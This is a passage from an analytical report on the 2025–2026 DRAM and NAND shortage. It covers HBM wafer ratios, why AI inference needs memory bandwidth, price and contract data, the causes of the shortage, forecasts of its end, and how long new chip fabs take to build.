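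Micron agrees that the ratio is rising but has not given a figure as high as four. In December 2025, its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) described a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" that would rise with each generation. By June 2026, Micron put the ratio at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). At the August lecture, Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni still gave a figure of about three, based on HBM3E, and when asked about newer parts, said the gap was "definitely not getting better".

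TrendForce's figures for HBM's share of DRAM wafers and bits allow a rough check of the ratio. If 22% of wafers supply 9% of bits, the other 78% supply 91%, so an ordinary wafer gives about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the end of 2025 and 2.9 for the end of 2027. Rounding could move each result by a few tenths, and all of them should be lower than Micron's ratio because some ordinary DRAM comes from older, less dense nodes. But TrendForce's figures show no jump in 2027, when it expects HBM4 to be the main product. A ratio of three is therefore well supported, but the ratio of four is a projection from one research firm.

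That projection will soon be tested, because the market was expected to switch from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*). Samsung forecast that HBM4 would bring in well over 60% of its HBM revenue in that period (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). Yields usually improve as production grows, which would lower the ratio again. Micron said in June that its HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected.

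If high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin accelerator use capacity that could have made 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If it takes four times as much, the same capacity could have supplied 96 phones.

### What the extra silicon buys

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 lines. At 10 billion transfers per second, with one bit per line and eight bits to a byte, it delivers

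2,048 × 10 billion / 8 = 2.56 terabytes per second.

The HBM stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of the chip's edge. Patel estimates that DDR5 could fit only 64 or 128 data lines along the same length. At 8 billion transfers per second, these would carry 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less than the HBM stack. The difference comes almost entirely from the number of lines, which is higher for HBM because the wiring on an interposer is much finer than on a circuit board.

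A chip designer cannot make up for this by adding more DDR5, because the chip has limited room along its edges. HBM usually takes up two sides of the processor, and the other two carry the connections to other chips.

A wafer of HBM holds fewer bits than a wafer of DDR5 but provides more bandwidth. An HBM4 stack provides about 213 gigabytes per second for each of its twelve DRAM dies, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. If the dies hold similar numbers of bits and the HBM die uses three to four times as much wafer capacity, a wafer of HBM4 provides about seven to nine times the bandwidth of a wafer of DDR5.

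At 8 gigabits per second per line, an HBM4 stack gives about 2 terabytes per second, according to TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026). Nvidia's original target for Rubin, 22 terabytes per second from eight stacks, required 10.7 gigabits per second per line, and the reduced figure of 19.2 terabytes per second requires 9.4 gigabits. This reduction fits with the difficulty that Chiam and colleagues described. Mujtaba's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026) reports that SK hynix has since shown an HBM4E stack with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 48 gigabytes of capacity.

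### Why generating text needs so much bandwidth

For every new token, the chip reads the model's weights and the conversation's working data, which is called the KV cache. The cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer of the model. The model compares the new token with the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. Storing the keys and values avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, but the cache grows with each one.

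Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is old but makes the arithmetic simple because it uses all of its 70.6 billion weights for every token. It has 80 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. That makes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token.

At one byte per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a KV cache of 16.4 gigabytes. The weights take up 70.6 gigabytes. A Rubin with 288 gigabytes could therefore hold the model and 13 such conversations, a total of 284 gigabytes, if nothing else used the memory.

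To write one token in each conversation, the chip reads all 284 gigabytes, which takes 14.8 milliseconds at 19.2 terabytes per second. The arithmetic requires about 5.2 trillion operations. Nvidia's specifications for a site with 40,000 Rubins imply 17.5 petaflops per chip on eight-bit numbers, so the arithmetic could take as little as 0.3 milliseconds, with the logic dies idle the rest of the time while data arrives from memory.

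Engineers often express this limit with the roofline model:

speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, bandwidth × operations per byte)

At these speeds, Rubin needs more than 900 operations for each byte it reads to keep its logic busy, while the Llama example provides 18. Serving more users at once raises the Llama figure, but only up to a limit, because each user adds another KV cache to read.

With HBM, each of the 13 conversations gets about 68 tokens per second. If DDR5 replaced the eight HBM stacks, total bandwidth would be about 1 terabyte per second by the higher of Patel's two figures, and each conversation would get fewer than four tokens per second. More capacity would not help, because the chip would only have more data to read. Some work could tolerate such speeds, and newer models have smaller caches. Both affect how far AI companies can reduce their use of HBM.

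Reinforcement learning has made memory bandwidth more important in training too. In this method, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the computing goes into generating text, and memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can do that.

### More memory in each accelerator

Nvidia's recent accelerators show how quickly memory has grown.

| Accelerator | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth |
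|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2E | 80 GB | about 2 TB/s |
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | about 3 TB/s |
| H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | HBM3E | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The memory in Nvidia's Rubin is more than twice as fast as the B300's but no larger in capacity. TrendForce therefore expects most of the growth in HBM demand in 2026 to come from other companies' AI chips, whose memory capacity is rising from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288.

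Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, is now expected to use less memory per GPU than planned. In March 2026 Nvidia showed a version with four logic dies and a terabyte of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. Later reports, summarised in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design*, suggest that Nvidia may use only two dies because the larger package was too hard to make. TrendForce now expects 384 gigabytes per GPU, which would equal eight of SK hynix's 48-gigabyte stacks. That is 192 gigabytes per logic die, down from the planned 256 but still a third more than in Rubin.

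HBM's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Annual component spending by the four largest American designers grew by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase, according to Epoch AI.

Memory's share is even larger when measured by area. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Sreeramaneni described a package with two full-size GPU dies and eight twelve-die memory stacks, the same layout as Rubin. The memory in that package has about eight times the area of the GPU dies. A Rubin's memory would take nearly a fifth of a DRAM wafer before any losses, while its GPU dies would take a thirtieth of a logic wafer. At 72,000 Rubins a month, the memory would take about 13,000 DRAM wafers a month, and more once faulty dies and stacks are counted.

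## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026: prices, contracts and causes

DRAM makers' revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was $1.90 per gigabit. Shipments, counted in bits, rose by only about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*. News reports often put the two percentages side by side, although they cover different periods. If shipments had grown by 4% in each of the last four quarters, they would be 17% higher than a year ago, and the average price would still have quadrupled.

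### High prices, rationing and missing supply

The word "shortage" can mean three things. Memory can be expensive but available to anyone who pays. Makers can ration it by keeping some prices below the market level and deciding how much each customer gets. Or output can be so low that buyers would take more at any price they are likely to face. The evidence clearly shows high prices for everyone and rationing for smaller customers. The evidence for a shortage at any likely price is weaker and mostly concerns the large cloud companies.

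Rationing comes from long-term agreements, which commit a maker and a customer to certain volumes over several years. Many also limit how far the price can move. Evertiq reports that price ceilings in these agreements apply to nearly half of the volume that customers buy. As a result, some makers' prices for server memory are rising more slowly than the market average, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

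Customers without such terms compete for what is left. Team Group, a Taiwanese company that assembles memory chips into modules, says its contracts don't supply enough chips. It buys the rest for immediate delivery on the spot market, at 30 to 50% above contract prices, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). Phone makers' allocations are also tight. PC makers received the volumes they had agreed for 2026, but 蘇 warns that their supply may shrink in 2027 as memory makers move capacity to servers.

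*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. Total output is very unlikely to fall that far, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. The figure more plausibly describes the supply left for customers without long-term agreements. If half of all output is already under contract, committing another 15 to 25% of total output would cut the remainder by 30 to 50%.

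Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, predicts that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods", though his company still gets chips by paying a premium. High prices have reduced demand. Some buyers now choose modules with less memory to stay within budget, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

The large cloud companies come closer to wanting more memory than they can get at any likely price. After signing long-term agreements, those in North America ordered still more server memory in the third quarter, and these orders were the main reason contract prices rose. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that when some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for 2027, North American companies quickly took the volume. They would evidently buy more than they can get at today's prices. Nobody has shown how much of that unmet demand would remain if prices doubled again.

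### How prices rose

The shortage began in the first half of 2025 with DDR4 and LPDDR4, older kinds of memory for computers and phones that makers were phasing out. The resulting price increases spread to all ordinary DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that makers' stocks were almost gone by November. Cloud companies were willing to pay more, and other buyers had to match their prices to keep their allocations, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

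The fastest increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled. The table combines TrendForce's revenue figures with reports of contract prices. The price increase for late 2025 is a forecast from TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*, and the one for early 2026 is from Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). Second-quarter revenue is from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The second- and third-quarter price increases are less reliable because TrendForce took them from other reports, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

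| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on the previous quarter | Change in contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% | Rising, no figure |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% | +45–50% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | +81% | +93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +25% | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 | not yet known | not yet known | +10–15% (forecast) |

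The contract price of a common chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The average price of all DRAM has risen less steeply. In the third quarter, revenue grew 25% and shipments grew 4%, which implies that the average price rose about 20%, half the reported increase in contract prices. Price ceilings probably explain much of the gap, and the average also includes HBM.

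SK hynix's results show how contracts can delay price increases. According to TrendForce, its prices rose more slowly than its competitors' in the second quarter because of its long-term contracts. Counterpoint Research found that its share of DRAM revenue had fallen from 39% to 25% in a year. In the third quarter, its DRAM revenue rose by 43%, the most of the three large makers.

Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK hynix's total revenue that quarter was 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) and its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won. That is an operating margin of about 80%, which is hard to explain for a mass-produced component without scarcity.

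Price growth has slowed since the summer. TrendForce says this is because long-term agreements cap prices and PC and phone makers can hardly absorb higher costs. Spot prices slipped slightly in late November, when the same DDR5 chip fell by 0.7% to $60.33 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). That is still 26% above the September contract price.

### What caused the shortage

Part of the cause is the slump of 2023, when memory makers lost money and cut investment. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that worldwide memory sales grew by nearly 79% in 2024 to $165 billion. That implies sales of about $92 billion in 2023, and DRAM sales alone are now more than twice that in a single quarter. Since a new factory takes years to build, the projects that makers cancelled or postponed in 2023 would have added supply in 2025 and 2026. Low investment explains why supply could not catch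 up, but the rapid growth in demand had other causes.

HBM has also taken wafers away from ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22% of the three largest makers' wafers by the end of 2026. If they used those wafers for ordinary DRAM instead, they could make 28% more of it, which is a large difference in a market where stocks were already low.

HBM cannot be the whole explanation, however, because NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, has become almost as scarce, and HBM contains none of it. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that NAND revenue rose by about 400% in the year to the third quarter, while shipments grew by 14%. This implies that NAND prices more than quadrupled, about as much as DRAM prices. Both kinds of memory go into servers, and both suffered from low investment after 2023.

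In 2026, demand for ordinary server memory grew faster than demand for HBM. Over the year to the third quarter, revenue from DDR, the standard memory of servers and PCs, rose by 500%, and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power kind, rose by almost 400%. HBM revenue nearly doubled, so its share of the market fell. These figures are from Counterpoint Research, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The firm attributes the change to AI agents, which do much of their work on ordinary processors (CPUs). AI data centres used to have four GPUs for each CPU and now have about two.

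Each CPU also has more memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each has 1.5 terabytes, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. A rack's 36 CPUs therefore have 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, while its 72 accelerators have about 21 terabytes of HBM. HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the rack's HBM uses about as much capacity as 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM would. The CPUs' memory therefore uses nearly as much wafer capacity as the accelerators' memory.

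Some buyers have also tried to reserve supply years ahead. The best-known case is OpenAI, which reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres, roughly 40% of world output according to CSIS. That maximum is about 70 times the number of wafers needed for the memory in Nvidia's monthly shipments of Rubin accelerators. OpenAI could not install that much soon, even if much of it went into ordinary servers, so the agreements cannot have removed 40% of the world's DRAM from the market in 2026. They may still have raised prices by making other buyers afraid of running out, though nobody has measured that effect.

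There is good evidence that some buyers are stockpiling. 蘇 reports that PC makers keep buying heavily despite weak sales because they expect supply to stay tight in 2027. Chinese cloud companies gave high stocks as one reason for cutting solid-state drive orders. The total amount in buyers' warehouses is unknown. Memory makers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, but that would be true whether customers were using the chips or storing them.

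Server demand after a period of low investment is probably the main cause of the shortage, since it fits both the timing and the rise in NAND prices. HBM made the DRAM shortage considerably worse. Advance deals and stockpiling affect the timing of orders more than the amount of memory buyers eventually use, so they could partly explain why prices rose so quickly, and their effect could reverse.

### How ordinary DRAM became as profitable as HBM

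HBM was the industry's most attractive product in 2025, and it made up 40% of SK hynix's DRAM sales in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *sk hynix tops dram market for three consecutive quarters* (2025). ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier. HBM3E had become cheaper, and its more expensive successor, HBM4, was late.

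A maker compares what it can earn from a wafer with each product. If HBM takes r times as much wafer capacity per bit, it brings in the same revenue per wafer only when

HBM price per bit = r × ordinary DRAM price per bit.

Counterpoint Research says that DRAM once sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. At a ratio of three, HBM had to sell for 60 to 90 cents to match it. The average for all DRAM is now $1.90, and ordinary DRAM is probably between $1.70 and $1.90. HBM would have to sell for about $5 to $5.70 per gigabit to match that, and for more after adding the extra cost of stacking.

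TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Most of that range is below the break-even price. A wafer of ordinary DRAM can therefore earn at least as much as a wafer of HBM, and it is simpler to produce, with fewer ways to lose a finished part.

This weakens the incentive to convert more lines to HBM and gives makers a strong position in negotiations with AI companies. Counterpoint Research expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 as a result. At TrendForce's prices, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Rubin would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, compared with about $1,000 for its logic dies.

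TrendForce still expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to grow in 2027, so memory makers are not abandoning HBM. Higher HBM prices would give them one reason to keep making it. They may also doubt that ordinary DRAM will stay this expensive, and may not want to lose their position as Nvidia suppliers for a temporary gain.

### Phones and PCs

The market researcher IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments have both dropped by about 20%. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then reportedly cut its orders for components. Samsung, which both makes memory and uses it in its phones, made a record operating profit in the third quarter, while its phone and network division made a loss. Other manufacturers keep their prices steady but put less memory in each device.

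In June 2026, American trade associations for industries such as carmaking, medical devices and telecommunications asked the Trump administration to address the shortage. Together, these industries have limited power to outbid data centres, which CSIS expects to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026.

### Forecasts of its end

Memory sellers expect the longest shortage. SK hynix says it could last through 2030, while Samsung expects it to last until 2028. Team Group does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, and expects the worst period to last until mid-2027. It sells modules and does not make the chips, but it also gains from rising prices. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

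| Forecaster | Expectation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Shortage could last through 2030 | Sells memory, is negotiating multi-year contracts |
| Samsung | Shortage until 2028 | Sells memory |
| Team Group | Balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Profits from rising module prices |
| TrendForce | Supply tight through 2027, prices nearly flat in the second half | Sells market data |
| Counterpoint Research | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Sells market data |
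| Willy Shih, Harvard Business School | New factories in volume in late 2027 or 2028, and booms end when supply arrives | No direct commercial interest known |

These forecasts disagree less than they seem, because some are about supply and others about price. If prices stop rising in mid-2027, memory will still cost several times what it did in 2025, and small buyers may still be unable to get all they want. Counterpoint Research itself expects prices to stay high throughout 2027, since most new factories will not start production until 2028.

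TrendForce's outlook for DRAM weakened quickly in November 2026. On 6 November it expected price increases to gain momentum in early 2027. By 18 November it forecast that prices would rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter, down from 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. A week later it lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports. That would still be 69% more than in 2026.

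Earlier forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In late 2025, Counterpoint Research expected the whole memory market, including NAND, to reach just over $400 billion in 2026, but DRAM alone passed $440 billion in the first three quarters. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) raised the expected total to $706 billion, which now also looks too low. Analysts without a direct interest in scarcity have predicted this market no better than the companies have, so their shorter forecasts deserve only a little more weight.

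### Whether the boom will end in a glut

The memory industry has long gone through booms followed by collapses. When prices are high, every maker builds new factories at once, the factories open at about the same time, and prices fall. Shih expects this to happen again. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of overcapacity.

Rationing can make the cycle worse through double ordering. A company that needs 100 chips but expects to receive only 60% of its order will order 167. If all its competitors do the same, makers see orders two-thirds above actual need and plan their factories accordingly. Once supply improves, the company cancels the extra orders and uses up its stock before buying more, so its orders can fall below 100 even though its needs have not changed. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, warns for similar reasons that announced demand is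 a poor guide to lasting investment.

NAND may already be at this turning point. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027 by more than North American ones have added, citing a lack of GPUs, high inventories and slow returns from AI. Manufacturers are set to increase output by 25 to 30%. Within two months of a record quarter, TrendForce now expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and all types of NAND to become cheaper from the second quarter.

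Cloud companies' budgets may also limit the DRAM boom. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grew by half between the two years. On those figures, their capital spending on everything else would have to fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with plans for many more data centres, so memory purchases may well be lower than estimated.

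Investors seem to share some of these doubts. At the end of October, SK hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-2026 peak, despite record profits. The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion below earlier forecasts if the large American technology companies reduce their spending.

The counterargument is that long-term contracts make this cycle different. SK hynix has such agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. Customers who have committed to buy cannot simply cancel when the market turns, and makers can plan factories around those commitments. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that these agreements could make prices less volatile. A Samsung executive has also played down the danger of smaller AI cloud companies running short of money, saying they make up only about 8% of the market.

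In one small test of the long-term agreements, Chinese cloud companies that reduced their server DRAM orders cut only what the agreements did not cover. But Team Group's complaint that it gets too little from its own contracts suggests that such agreements do not bind makers very tightly, at least towards smaller customers. It is also unclear whether makers would enforce the agreements against their largest customers in a slump, when they would want to keep those customers for the next boom.

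Even if the contracts hold, they would protect only part of the market. If half of demand is under contract and total demand drops by 10%, uncontracted demand has to drop by 20%, and spot prices could fall steeply. SK hynix says its output is effectively sold until 2029, but that includes agreements it is still negotiating. The firm commitments it has reported cover 2027 and 2028, and much of the new factory capacity will not start production until 2028. If AI companies keep spending until then, the contracts will help least when the extra supply arrives.

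## New chip factories: why they take years and what is being built

SK hynix approved its first fab in Yongin, south of Seoul, in July 2024. The fab will ship its first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). That is more than three years after approval, even though the project is ahead of its original schedule and SK hynix has earned record profits in the meantime.

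### From an empty site to saleable chips

Finding a site and getting permission to build can take a few months or several years. Micron announced a fab in New York in 2022 and planned to start building in 2024. In September 2025 it was still working on the environmental study, according to AllMind's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. It poured the first concrete in July 2026, according to *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026). *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) calls this ahead of schedule, which must refer to a later schedule than the 2022 one. A fab that Micron announced at about the same time, next to its existing site in Boise, Idaho, should produce wafers about two years before the New York fab.

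Builders next construct the shell and the first cleanroom. SK hynix's Yongin fab has 14 floors above ground, with three production levels stacked inside, according to Han (2026), *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*. It also needs its own wastewater plant and a separate building for cooling and other utilities. The cleanroom's ventilation system is large because it replaces all the air every three seconds, according to Patel.

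| SK hynix fab | Start of construction | First cleanroom or completion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, first plan | October 2022 | Early 2025 | About 28 |
| M15X, second plan | April 2024 | November 2025 | 19 |
| Yongin, first fab | February 2025 | February 2027 | 24 |
| M17 | February 2027 | December 2028 | 22 |
| Yongin, second fab | July 2027 | June 2029 | 23 |

The machines, called tools, can go in once the cleanroom is open. SK hynix began ordering tools for Yongin about seven months before the cleanroom's opening date, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). Technicians install and connect the tools, run test wafers and adjust the process until the results match those of an existing fab. Customers then test the chips before accepting them, a step called qualification. SK hynix allows eight to ten months between the opening of the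 cleanroom and the first production wafers.

Output is still small at that point because yields start low and the first tools fill only part of the building. A fab often needs another year or more to reach full production. Experience can shorten this stage. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports that the company's newest DRAM node reached mature yields 50% faster than the node before it.

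### Announced, equipped and producing capacity

Companies announce capacity long before they can use it. Announced capacity is what a company says it will build, equipped capacity has tools installed in a finished cleanroom, and producing capacity makes wafers that customers buy.

In June 2026 SK hynix said it would spend 1,100 trillion won ($710 billion) at three Korean sites over the coming decades (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It has approved 31 trillion won for the first fab at Yongin, which currently produces nothing. The first tools it ordered can process about 20,000 wafers a month. CSIS's figures for OpenAI's reservations imply that the world makes roughly 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month, so these tools will add less than 1% to world output.

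Board approvals can cover much less than the announced total. SK hynix's chief executive put the cost of M17, a future NAND fab in Cheongju, at 80 trillion won, according to Edaily. The board has approved 19.1 trillion, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). The proportions were similar at M15X, a DRAM fab in the same city, where the building was to cost 5.3 trillion won and the whole fab over 20 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 20 Trillion Won in Next-Generation DRAM Production*. A finished building may therefore represent only about a quarter of the investment in a working fab.

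M15X was also delayed. SK hynix's original announcement, reproduced by TechPowerUp, planned for the building to be finished in early 2025. Memory prices then collapsed, and the company suspended the work. SK hynix says it approved the fab again in April 2024, with completion in November 2025. Without the delay of about nine months, it would have had a new building ready for tools just as the DRAM shortage began.

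The first Yongin fab, by contrast, is ahead of its original schedule. Construction began in February 2025 instead of March because the city approved it early, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. A year later, SK hynix moved the opening of the first cleanroom from May to February 2027 and added 21.6 trillion won to the budget, as The Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In* reports. This more than tripled the budget. The added money will pay for five more cleanrooms in the same fab by the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix adds $15 bil. investment to Yongin cluster* (2026).

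### Why money alone does not shorten the wait

Micron has enough money to build factories. In the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, it had $33.2 billion left after capital spending, as 鲍 reports in *美光电话会*. It plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares. Its gross margin was 87%, so it would have a strong reason to spend that cash on production instead if doing so could yield more wafers next year. Caution about the market may also be part of why it plans to return the cash.

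Extra money lets a company build more fabs at once. SK hynix has moved up the completion of the whole Yongin cluster from 2045 to 2033, but it still allows almost two years between the start of construction and the first cleanroom in its second fab there. The steps have to happen in order, because a company can't install tools in an unfinished cleanroom or test a process without tools. Hiring more people could speed up some steps, but in June Micron listed a shortage of skilled workers among the limits on expansion, along with construction times and permits, according to moomoo. TechInsights also wrote in *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) that normal construction schedules "offer no quick fix".

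The best shortcut is to buy an existing cleanroom. In January 2026, Micron agreed to buy a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from Powerchip, which makes older kinds of chips. Micron expected significant DRAM output from the second half of 2027, 18 to 24 months after the deal. Even this route is slow because each kind of chip needs a different mix of tools. Patel says that companies cannot quickly convert a logic or NAND fab to DRAM, and that even existing DRAM fabs need a lot of new equipment to move to the next node.

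Newer nodes also take up more floor space because they have more process steps, so some of the new cleanroom space will replace lost capacity. SK hynix once enlarged its cleanroom in Wuxi, China, partly to avoid such a loss, according to an old announcement on TechPowerUp. In October, the company's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said that it is getting harder to raise output by shrinking the circuits and that the new fabs are partly for changes in technology, as 정 and 황 (2026) report in *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*.

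Cleanroom space was the limit on chip production in 2026 because companies had started too few buildings several years earlier. Patel says low prices kept memory makers from building new fabs for three or four years. Rising demand then took about a year to raise prices, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. Patel therefore expects few significant new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. TSMC is also short of cleanroom space, according to Chiam and colleagues.

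Patel expects EUV machines to become the next limit once the new buildings open, because companies will need tools to fill them. That depends on the buildings opening on time and on chipmakers wanting to fill them. If AI demand weakens, some of the new cleanrooms could stay empty even if tools are available.

### Capital spending and the main projects

TSMC invested about $100 billion from 2023 to 2025, roughly $30 billion in each of the first two years and $40 billion in the third, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in Patel's interview. In January 2026, TSMC told investors it expected to invest $52 to $56 billion that year.

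Micron's plans have grown even faster. In December 2025 it raised its budget for fiscal 2026, which ended in early September, to about $20 billion, according to MarketBeat (2025). Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reports that by March the budget was above $25 billion and Micron planned to raise it by more than $10 billion in fiscal 2027. In September Micron said it would spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, which makes over $50 billion for the year. Most of the increase will go into buildings, which will not produce chips for years.

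The table lists the main projects. Companies rarely say how many wafers a new fab will make, so most of that column is empty.

| Company and site | Product | Wafers a month | State of work | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, including HBM | – | First cleanroom opened in late 2025 | 2026 |
| SK hynix, Yongin, first fab | DRAM | 20,000 from first tools | First phase about 86% complete | Q4 2027 |
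| SK hynix, Yongin, second fab | DRAM | – | Construction starts July 2027 | After June 2029 |
| SK hynix M17, Cheongju | NAND | – | Construction starts February 2027 | First half of 2029 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Memory | – | Work on the frame resumed after a pause | 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | DRAM | – | Under construction | Mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho, second fab | DRAM | – | In design in September 2025 | After 2028 |
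| Micron, New York | DRAM | – | First concrete July 2026 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM | – | Existing fab, first EUV machine installed in 2025 | Already producing |
| Micron, Tongluo | DRAM | – | Bought from Powerchip, needs new tools | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan, newest fab | 3 nm logic | – | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3 nm logic | – | Building finished | Second half of 2027 |
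| Intel, Ohio | Logic | – | Delayed by about five years | 2030 or 2031 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm logic | – | Pilot line since 2025 | 2027 |
| Terafab | AI chips | 1,000,000 | Proposal | – |

The entries for Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are based on what the companies said in 2025 and may be out of date. For New York, 박 gives 2029 and *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026) gives 2030.

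Public money was decisive for Rapidus, a Japanese start-up founded in 2022 that gets most of its funding from the state. The role of public money in Micron's American projects is harder to judge. Micron has signed for up to about $6 billion in federal grants, paid as construction reaches agreed milestones. That is 2 to 3% of the more than $250 billion it plans to invest in the United States through 2035. The federal tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 to 35% of qualifying investment, matters more. Projects must start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which gave Micron a strong reason to begin in New York this year, even though the fab's output is years away.

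Terafab is Elon Musk's plan for a fab that would make a million wafers a month, about six times TSMC's target for all its 3-nanometre logic. No company has a single fab that large. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but rejects the idea that it could be less clean than a normal one. He thinks the manufacturing process, which TSMC, Intel and Samsung have each spent decades learning, is harder. Musk would also have to order tools from the same suppliers as everyone else, around the time Patel expects tools to become the bottleneck.

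### When waiting beats building

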